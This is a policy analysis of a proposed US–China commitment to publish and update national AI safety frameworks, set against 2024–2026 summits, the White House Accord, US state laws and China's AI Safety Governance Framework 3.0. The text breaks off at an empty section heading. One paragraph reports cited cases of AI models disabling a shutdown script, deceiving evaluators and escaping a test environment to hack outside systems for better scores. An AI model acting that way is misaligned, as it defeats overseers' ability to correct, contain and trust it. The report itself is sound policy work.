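# Joint US–China commitments to publish and update national AI safety frameworks

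## What is proposed, and what the two leaders have agreed so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and their governments have talked on and off about its dangers since 2024. Under one proposal for a next step, each government would promise, at a meeting of the two leaders, to publish a national AI safety framework and revise it at set intervals. A national AI safety framework is a document, issued or endorsed by a government, that lists the AI risks it covers, sets out what developers and public agencies must or should do about them, and specifies who is responsible. Each country would write its own rules, and the promise would not need a treaty.

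The proposal has four parts, and a government could keep some of them while breaking others.

- Publish: each government puts its framework where the other government, and everyone else, can read it. An internal directive would not count.
- Revise: fixed dates or events oblige each government to update the text, because a document written for this year's models ages quickly.
- Share core elements: both documents cover the same three subjects. This means common headings, with no exchange of secrets and no identical rules.
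- Announce at a leaders' meeting: the two presidents make the promise together, in public, which gives each bureaucracy an instruction from the top.

The three shared subjects are pre-deployment testing, incident response and transparency for high-risk uses. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before it is released or used. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes or nearly causes serious harm. A high-risk use is one where error or misuse could gravely harm people, infrastructure or security, though the two countries differ on which uses qualify.

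Such a promise would be a joint commitment, in which both governments state together that each will do something at home. It differs from parallel action, in which each side would have acted anyway for its own reasons. The difference matters for judging compliance because both countries already issue AI policy documents, and a new edition proves little unless the commitment required it.

The proposal has no known founding text. It combines several related ideas. For example, Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, has called for nonbinding safety guidelines, and US officials repeatedly mentioned shared "best practices" in their 2026 statements.

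### Why frontier models worry both governments

The proposal chiefly concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Because these models are general-purpose, one that can repair software can also search it for flaws that an intruder could exploit, and its developer cannot easily remove one skill and keep the other. A criminal group with access to such a model gains expertise that it would otherwise have to hire or train. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make misuse harder to control because nobody can recall them after release.

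Both governments have an interest in keeping that expertise away from groups that neither of them controls. Threats of retaliation deter states better than they deter a gang that nobody can locate. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a concern of both countries. In a May 2026 CNBC interview, which the newsletter Geopolitechs transcribed in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. He had just described a jump in capability with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic.

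The two sides are not equally worried, though. By November, Bessent was telling CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but the quoted remarks include no evidence for this. They show how quickly a conversation about criminals can turn into one about the other country's companies.

### From Geneva to Beijing, May 2024 to May 2026

US and Chinese government officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the meeting produced no joint statement, specific project or framework of rules. In their separate readouts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese used much the same language. Both sides acknowledged that AI brought opportunities and serious risks, and signalled interest in continuing the talks. The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the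 Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI sector.

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the United States. For China, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led, and the agencies that usually handle technical AI governance only supported it. The Chinese officials who negotiate a framework commitment may therefore not be the ones who would have to write the framework.

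The next leader-level result was a narrow one in Lima in November 2024, when the two sides affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next discussion of AI between the leaders to produce a result took place at the first Trump–Xi summit of 2026, in Beijing in mid-May.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit has no item on AI. Lack of space is an unlikely reason, since the document lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the licences of more than 400 beef facilities. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

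Trump himself sounded lukewarm in May. When Fox News asked him about guardrails, he said that the leaders had discussed them, that it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails".

The record does not support some news aggregators' descriptions of a signed AI pact from this summit. The White House text doesn't mention AI, and China said only several days after the leaders met that they had agreed to start talks on it. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

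One phrase in the readouts changed over the year, showing how shared wording develops. The May fact sheet based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The September fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), used "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words Xi used in November.

### The September texts

By July the dialogue had an agenda. Asia Times (2026) reported that frontier model risks and intellectual property protection would be the top items for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent met Chinese officials, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng, on the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents at that meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking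 AI guardrails*, called this round the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had held earlier talks in Geneva.

The leaders met in Washington on 24 September. The White House released its fact sheet late the next evening, and the Chinese State Council published its version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the passages on AI side by side, and their wording is nearly identical.

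| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
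| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

This is the firmest agreement on AI in the record. The two governments' sentences are so similar that officials very probably negotiated the wording. The agreement is still informal, since each side published its own text and neither passage mentions a signature. It also commits them to little, because the dialogue exists to "exchange views", which obliges neither side to change a domestic rule. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel or what each side would tell the other.

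The two governments differ over what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, The Korea Times reported. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use his term, a claim repeated in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports, in Arabic, a Chinese spokesperson's statement that China attached importance to the US position on the name and respected Washington's wording, which falls well short of adopting the term.

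Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. If a commitment on "SI" did not define the term, readers in Washington could take it to cover today's models, while readers elsewhere could take it to cover nothing that yet exists. In the September texts, each side avoided this problem by using its own word for the same item. That works for a dialogue, but a framework that specifies which models companies should test would need a definition.

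Trump played the subject down that same week. Before the summit, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Xi said publicly that AI must always remain under human control. After the summit, according to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject. His administration had already published an agreement by then.

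### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent has come closest of any official to describing the content of the proposal, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) carried the prepared remarks.

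That puts pre-deployment testing, one of the three core elements, on the American agenda. However, this was an expectation that one side voiced nine days before the meeting. Exchanging practices is also a weaker commitment than requiring tests, because the two governments could share evaluation methods for years without obliging any company to test its models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese readout from the state news agency Xinhua, includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm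 products, energy and super intelligence", using the last term as another name for AI.

According to the readout, the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for the overall relationship, but it describes no AI content in that plan. It does not mention model testing, guardrails, military AI or the incident channel, and it gives no sign that the dialogue held its November exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the leaders' meeting itself might be the exchange, which would satisfy both "by November" and "in November" without any technical officials attending.

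Silence in a Chinese readout is weak evidence that something did not happen. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) listed other subjects that Beijing's version left out, including the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, some of which Trump said the leaders had discussed. The silence does establish that China has not publicly bound itself.

In Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued a joint Declaration Toward Peace. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), it reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won" and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. So the leaders could agree on shared language that week when they wanted to, and the reported agreement concerns nuclear weapons.

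### "Joint guardrails" and the military statement

Trump made the boldest claims about AI the next day, at a White House press conference on 20 November. He said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) quotes these remarks and adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. In a separate Fox News interview, quoted by Frudd, Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and ruled out anything that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

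This is a real shift for Trump. In May he called guardrails awkward between competitors, and in September he did not take the subject further. This time he claimed an agreement to build them. But his claim is in the future tense, and neither government has pointed to a document that supports it. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, softened the claim further, reporting Trump as saying that the two countries *could* work together on safeguards.

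BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, said on 19 November that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety management. Xinhua's readout does not include that phrase, and Trump's reported words the next day were "joint guardrails". "Minimum" would imply that the two sides had agreed on a set of basic requirements, and nobody has described one. Trump's wording, attributed to him, is therefore the better one to cite for the Shenzhen outcome.

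Also on 20 November, Bessent made the second American claim, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. As reported by Frudd and in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

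The first of these rules would apply to a drone choosing a target, while one officer approving the start of a campaign might satisfy the third. On 28 November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's sentence about human control does not mention the military, so it is compatible with all three versions and confirms none of them. In any case, the understanding would govern the conduct of armed forces, which a framework addressed to developers and civilian agencies might not cover.

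### The Miami summit

The next occasion for an announcement is the G20 leaders' summit on 14–15 December, at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit as a setting for a Trump–Xi meeting. Both leaders confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

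Later reports differ on what Trump said about Xi's attendance at the G20 summit in Miami. AiF's Russian-language report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) says Trump told Fox News about two weeks beforehand that Xi was coming. Realitatea's Romanian-language report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) says he told journalists only that China would be represented in some form, without naming anyone. It lists the summit's main themes as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. A safety commitment could fit under new technologies, though it would fit awkwardly with deregulation.

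### The four parts against the record

The two governments have not agreed to publish or update national AI safety frameworks, and no statement from either side commits it to issue one. "Joint guardrails" could turn out to mean a shared list of principles, a military understanding or nothing at all. The September texts set the month for one further exchange of views, but no schedule for updating a framework.

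The two governments have made uneven progress on the proposal's core elements. Both have confirmed in writing that they will set up a channel to warn each other about incidents, but this leaves open what each must do at home. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices on testing, though no Chinese text has confirmed this. The record does not mention transparency for high-risk uses.

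That leaves the leaders' meeting. The two leaders have not promised to address AI each time they meet, but each of the three summits of 2026 led to an announcement about AI within days. Only the September summit led to matching texts from both governments.

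## Which documents would count as each country's national framework

China already publishes a document with the right name and roughly the right contents, but it has no legal force. The United States has no single equivalent. Its federal documents on AI safety are voluntary or address only government agencies. The binding duties on frontier developers come from state legislatures, and a president cannot make commitments on their behalf. If the joint text committed each side only to "publish its national AI safety framework", the US government would have to decide afterwards what counted as its framework.

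### What Washington could put forward

The oldest candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, measures those risks and acts on the results. It also covers monitoring after deployment, including incident response and recovery. In 2024, NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which lists help with chemical and biological weapons among the risks. The framework provides a method for finding risks, but it doesn't specify which models a particular company should test or which results should stop a release.

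America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, lists actions for federal agencies to take. It opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also recommends that the government lead in evaluating national security risks in frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the plan the guiding strategy for US AI policy but found few concrete details on how the administration meant to carry out the safety parts.

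The administration came closest to making testing mandatory in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic had released its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, to a restricted group. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, then spoke of an order under which companies would release future models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order issued in June instead set up a voluntary arrangement, according to CSIS, through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. In the same period, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

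The US government did bind a company that month, but it used export controls. On 12 June it issued a directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A document meant to reassure Beijing is unlikely to mention that kind of power.

### The White House Accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, five days after the Washington summit. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text fits on one page and, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it, commits each company to four layers of control:

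- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls
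- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new legal duties. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

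Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that each company picks its own auditor and that the accord prescribes no testing method. The auditor's findings go to the company's board. The quoted text does not require a company to share them with the government or the public, or to report incidents to anyone outside the company. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, but the text sets no date for a revised accord.

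Coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing. Meta signed, but it isn't among the five companies that CSIS lists as having such agreements. To cover every leading US developer, a drafter would have to combine the list of signatories with the CSIS list, and would still be relying on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

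On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order also gave the government 60 days, which ran out on 28 November, to propose a federal definition of the term. Any new US framework would presumably have to use that definition, so the definition could determine which models the framework covers.

### State laws, and the missing federal one

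The binding US rules on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315 in the first half of 2026.

CSIS compared these three with other state bills, the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All of them included four obligations: a developer must write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. In these laws, a "safety framework" is a company's own document. A national framework would sit above it, and a joint text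 should distinguish between the two.

These laws cover only the few developers of models above high thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue, and they define catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. They regulate models based mainly on their power rather than their use. The US frontier laws therefore cover the transparency part of "transparency for high-risk uses", but not obviously the part about high-risk uses.

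Congress has not filled the gap with a law, as far as the record shows. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light federal law that would override state rules. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 still describes a federal bill as a possibility, and the accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps". *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, lists developer audits, kill switches and a ban on developing superintelligence among the ideas under discussion in Congress, which suggests that a vote is not close.

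The administration also calls this planned law, whose main purpose is to stop states from regulating AI, a "national policy framework". If a joint text promised a "national AI framework" without the word "safety", Washington could claim to comply by passing a law that removed most of the existing duties.

### What Beijing could put forward

China's obvious candidate is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 3.0 replaced the 2025 edition on 14 September 2026, ten days before the Washington summit, but many English-language summaries still treat the 2025 edition, described in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, as the latest. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0. It wrote the text under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies,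 according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency (新华网).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is about 130 pages long and contains the full text in both Chinese and English. It divides risks into those inherent in the models, data and computing equipment, those that arise when people apply AI, and knock-on effects on society. It gives technical countermeasures for each group, followed by measures for government and separate guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems. An appendix covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

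Safety researchers in California would recognise much of this. The framework warns that models may acquire system privileges without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. One of its five governing principles is preventing loss of control.

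In the state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), an official from one of the drafting bodies described a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The report also mentions emergency procedures that should let companies find, locate and deal with problems. Another official admitted that regular professional testing still had gaps, for instance in checking for poisoned training data and for back doors in open-source components.

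The framework is not mandatory, but regulators can still use it as a yardstick for judging companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, in a state television interview carried by 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies thus have a reason to follow it because of what regulators might do under other rules.

Version 3.0 counts as endorsed by the government, even though it came from a standards committee, because the foreign ministry's spokesman described it as released by "Chinese authorities," according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

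### The binding rules behind the Chinese framework

Chinese companies' legally binding duties are in other texts. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023, bind anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, it must complete both steps before launch. The Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally, however capable it is.

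The Cybersecurity Law ranks higher because the legislature passed it. Lawmakers amended it in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. The article directs the state to support research and computing infrastructure while improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it puts no specific duty on developers. The law's older provisions on contingency plans and reporting for network incidents do bind companies, and they apply to AI services that run on networks.

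National standards supply the detail, and the prefix in a standard's number shows how binding it is. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. Most of the AI safety standards are voluntary. TC260's 2024 technical document on basic safety requirements for generative AI, TC260-003, became the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025. GB/Z 185-2026, the standard on AI agent identity that OhmyNews mentions, is guidance. A voluntary standard can still be influential when a regulator uses it to judge filings, as happened with TC260-003.

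China may set firmer rules for AI agents. In May 2026 its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that, under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety.

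China has no general AI law. Legal scholars have published drafts of one, and an official quoted in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) said research into broader legislation was speeding up.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | Whom it binds | Core elements it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | All three, in general terms |
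| US: AI Action Plan | White House, July 2025 | Policy plan | Nobody directly; steers federal agencies | Testing |
| US: order on pre-release access | President, June 2026 | Executive order; companies join by choice | Federal agencies | Testing |
| US: White House Accord | President and six companies, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, not enforceable | Nobody in law; six companies promised to comply | Testing in part; fixing problems internally |
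| US: California SB 53 | State law, signed September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Risk assessment, incident reports, transparency about models |
| US: New York RAISE Act | State law, signed December 2025 | Binding from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Risk assessment, incident reports, transparency about models |
| US: Illinois SB 315 | State legislature, approved by June 2026 | Binding once in force | Developers of the largest models | Risk assessment with outside evaluation, transparency about models |
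| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, 14 September 2026 | Guidance | Nobody; regulators can use it as a yardstick | Testing and incident response; transparency as a principle |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and six agencies, July 2023 | Binding regulation | Providers of services to the public | Testing, through assessment and filing; some transparency |
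| China: Cybersecurity Law | National legislature, amended October 2025 | Binding statute | Network operators; the AI article addresses the state | Incident response |
| China: policy on AI agents | Three central agencies, May 2026 | Government policy | Addressed to developers of agents | Incident response, informing users |
| China: national AI standards | TC260 and other standards bodies, various dates | Mostly recommended | Providers, where a regulator applies them | Testing, some transparency |

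### How far the two countries' documents already agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), presented at the academic conference FAccT, is the most systematic comparison of the two bodies of rules. It covers 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Sixteen came from companies, 13 of them Chinese. The rest were mostly government texts, plus a few from the Chinese Communist Party and two widely discussed Chinese proposals for an AI law. It leaves out state and city rules, international declarations and think-tank reports.

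Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and tagged passages by type of risk and governance approach, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University taxonomy. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then independently judged how much the countries agreed on each topic and resolved disagreements through discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also notable differences, and "weak" that the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the topic differently.

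- Strong: concern that users know too little about the systems they deal with, concern about unreliable systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and consultation with outside groups.
- Moderate: concern about robustness, bias, unexplainable models, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. Model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, registration and watermarking also fell here.
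- Weak: concern about privacy, and the use of risk assessments, information disclosure, limits on inputs such as data and computing power, liability rules and pilot schemes.

These results are mixed for the proposal's core elements. Testing has moderate support, but the two countries tested for different things. In the American documents, testing meant checking whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be without AI. A leading Chinese benchmark classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", near gambling and pornography, so it checked for forbidden output. Americans considered outside auditors desirable in themselves, while an Alibaba white paper treated them as a fallback for companies that couldn't do the evaluation themselves.

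Both countries are strongly concerned that users lack information, but they agree only weakly on disclosure as a remedy. Negotiators could therefore agree quickly to include a section on transparency, then take much longer to agree on its contents. The study's taxonomy had no category for incident response, so it offers little guidance on the one core element that the leaders have since taken up in writing.

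Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge most of their method's limits. They calculated no statistical measure of agreement between coders, and documents may differ from practice. The larger problem is that the study is out of date. For the US, it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024, after the team had finished its analysis. The study also excluded state rules, so it would have left out SB 53 and RAISE even if they had existed. It therefore provides little information about the documents the two governments would most likely put forward today.

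The gap on dangerous capabilities has probably narrowed. The study found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that evade human control, but version 3.0 discusses such models at length. In the United States, the federal order that accounted for much of the agreement is no longer in force, and voluntary arrangements have replaced part of it. A new comparison might well find more agreement about the risks and less about what government should do.

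### A new American document or a compilation

A new federal document would be a single text with one issuer. It could cover incident response and transparency, which the accord leaves out, and name the agency responsible for each task. CAISI is the natural choice to write it, since it already runs the testing agreements.

Such a document could not bind companies. Without a new statute, CAISI cannot oblige a developer to submit a model, and the June order shows that the White House considered going further and decided against it. The next president could also revoke a document that rests on presidential authority alone, as happened to Biden's order. It could still bind federal agencies, for example by requiring CAISI to state what it tests for and by giving one office the job of receiving incident reports. These changes would be modest, but outsiders could check whether they had been made.

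A compilation would be faster, because its parts already exist. NIST's framework would supply the method, the June order the testing arrangement, and the accord the companies' internal controls. The state laws would supply almost all the duties that a developer could be punished for ignoring, but including them would be awkward for the Trump administration. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. His administration would be presenting China with rules that it was trying to abolish at home, and it couldn't promise to update them, since that is up to legislators in California, New York and Illinois.

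The parts of a bare compilation also use different terms and cover different companies. Since the compilation has no author, nobody would be responsible for noticing that the accord has no procedure for warning the government about an incident.

The best test of a compilation is whether a reader can learn from it who must do what. A web page with seven links should not count. A single text could count if a federal agency issued it under its own name, marked which parts bind whom, filled the gaps on incidents and transparency, and took responsibility for revising it. An annex could describe current state laws without promising to keep them. The result would be a short new federal document with attachments, which is probably the most that the executive branch could deliver without Congress.

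The US government might also try to submit the accord by itself. The accord comes close to meeting the literal definition of a national framework, because the president endorsed a text that lists risks, sets out what companies should do and makes a board committee responsible. But it gives public agencies no tasks and covers one core element in part. It would therefore fail a joint commitment that required all three core elements, though it might satisfy one that required only "a framework".

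### Guidance in front, duties behind

China has the easier task because version 3.0 of its framework is public, bilingual and recent, and TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. But version 3.0 predates any joint commitment, so if China only cited it, the two countries would be acting in parallel rather than jointly. The first document that could count as a response to a joint commitment is the next version, or a supplement written for that purpose.

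The framework would also impose no duties. China could offer its binding rules instead, but the generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, and much of their text concerns the content those services generate. They don't cover the case that worries both governments most, a powerful model that a company is still testing in-house. The measures, the Cybersecurity Law and the agent policy also come from different bodies, so this compilation, like the American one, would have no single author.

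Combining the two would solve most of this. OhmyNews describes a chain in which the framework feeds into national standards, the standards into rules for each industry, and those rules into company practice. An annex to the framework could set out that chain and list any binding rule beside each recommendation on testing, incidents and high-risk uses. Blanks would show where China has only guidance. This would take TC260 little effort, though the Cyberspace Administration may not want to publicize the gaps.

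Some of the contents will annoy US officials whatever the document's legal status. TC260's list of AI's inherent risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which describes US policy. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The United States could accept that the document counts as a national framework without accepting its claims about chips, and it would be wise to put that distinction in writing.

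The same standard of legal force has to apply to both countries' frameworks. If the United States accepts nonbinding guidance as China's framework, it can hardly be faulted for publishing guidance of its own, and China would probably be content with that. If American negotiators insist on binding rules, they will be asking China for something their own federal government cannot currently provide.

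## Choosing the form and wording of the commitment

Negotiators can choose from four forms. The weakest is talks that commit neither country to anything, and the strongest is limits that bind both. Under the proposal to publish national frameworks, the two countries would mostly make parallel pledges, with a little common content in the three core elements.

| Form | What it obliges | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | If one side defaults |
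|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices | Attending and sharing information | May pass on methods that also make models more capable | Has to show how well it tests its models | The other side stops sharing, but nobody has broken a promise |
| Parallel national pledges | Each government does at home what it announced | Has to publish a federal text | Can no longer skip or delay a text it already issues | Public embarrassment; the other side's pledge still stands |
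| Common minimum content | Both governments adopt the same agreed items | Promises content that it cannot impose on companies without a new law | Accepts definitions negotiated with a rival | The other side can name the missing item and may drop its own |
| Binding limits | Both restrict certain training, releases or uses | Slows the leading country; a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate | Accepts inspection and may be stuck in second place | The side that complied may already have lost ground |

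### Exchange without commitment

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take the most modest position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, including AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a binding treaty "or even shared norms" as the aim, because they think the two governments need to rebuild a minimum of trust before they can discuss red lines or limits on releases.

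In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) agreed with Kyle Chan that the summit should lead to nonbinding safety guidelines. In their July commentary two months later, they asked for less, dropping the guidelines without explaining why.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose modelling an exchange on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. In their view, such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit from attending. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a similar argument for discussing a structured list of shared risks instead of every aspect of AI governance at once.

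An exchange can be useful even though it restrains neither country. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

An exchange is easy to stop, and its value is hard to judge. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. He suspects that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting another item for a summit document. An outsider would struggle to tell that kind of dialogue from a useful one, since neither produces anything to read.

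### Pledges in parallel

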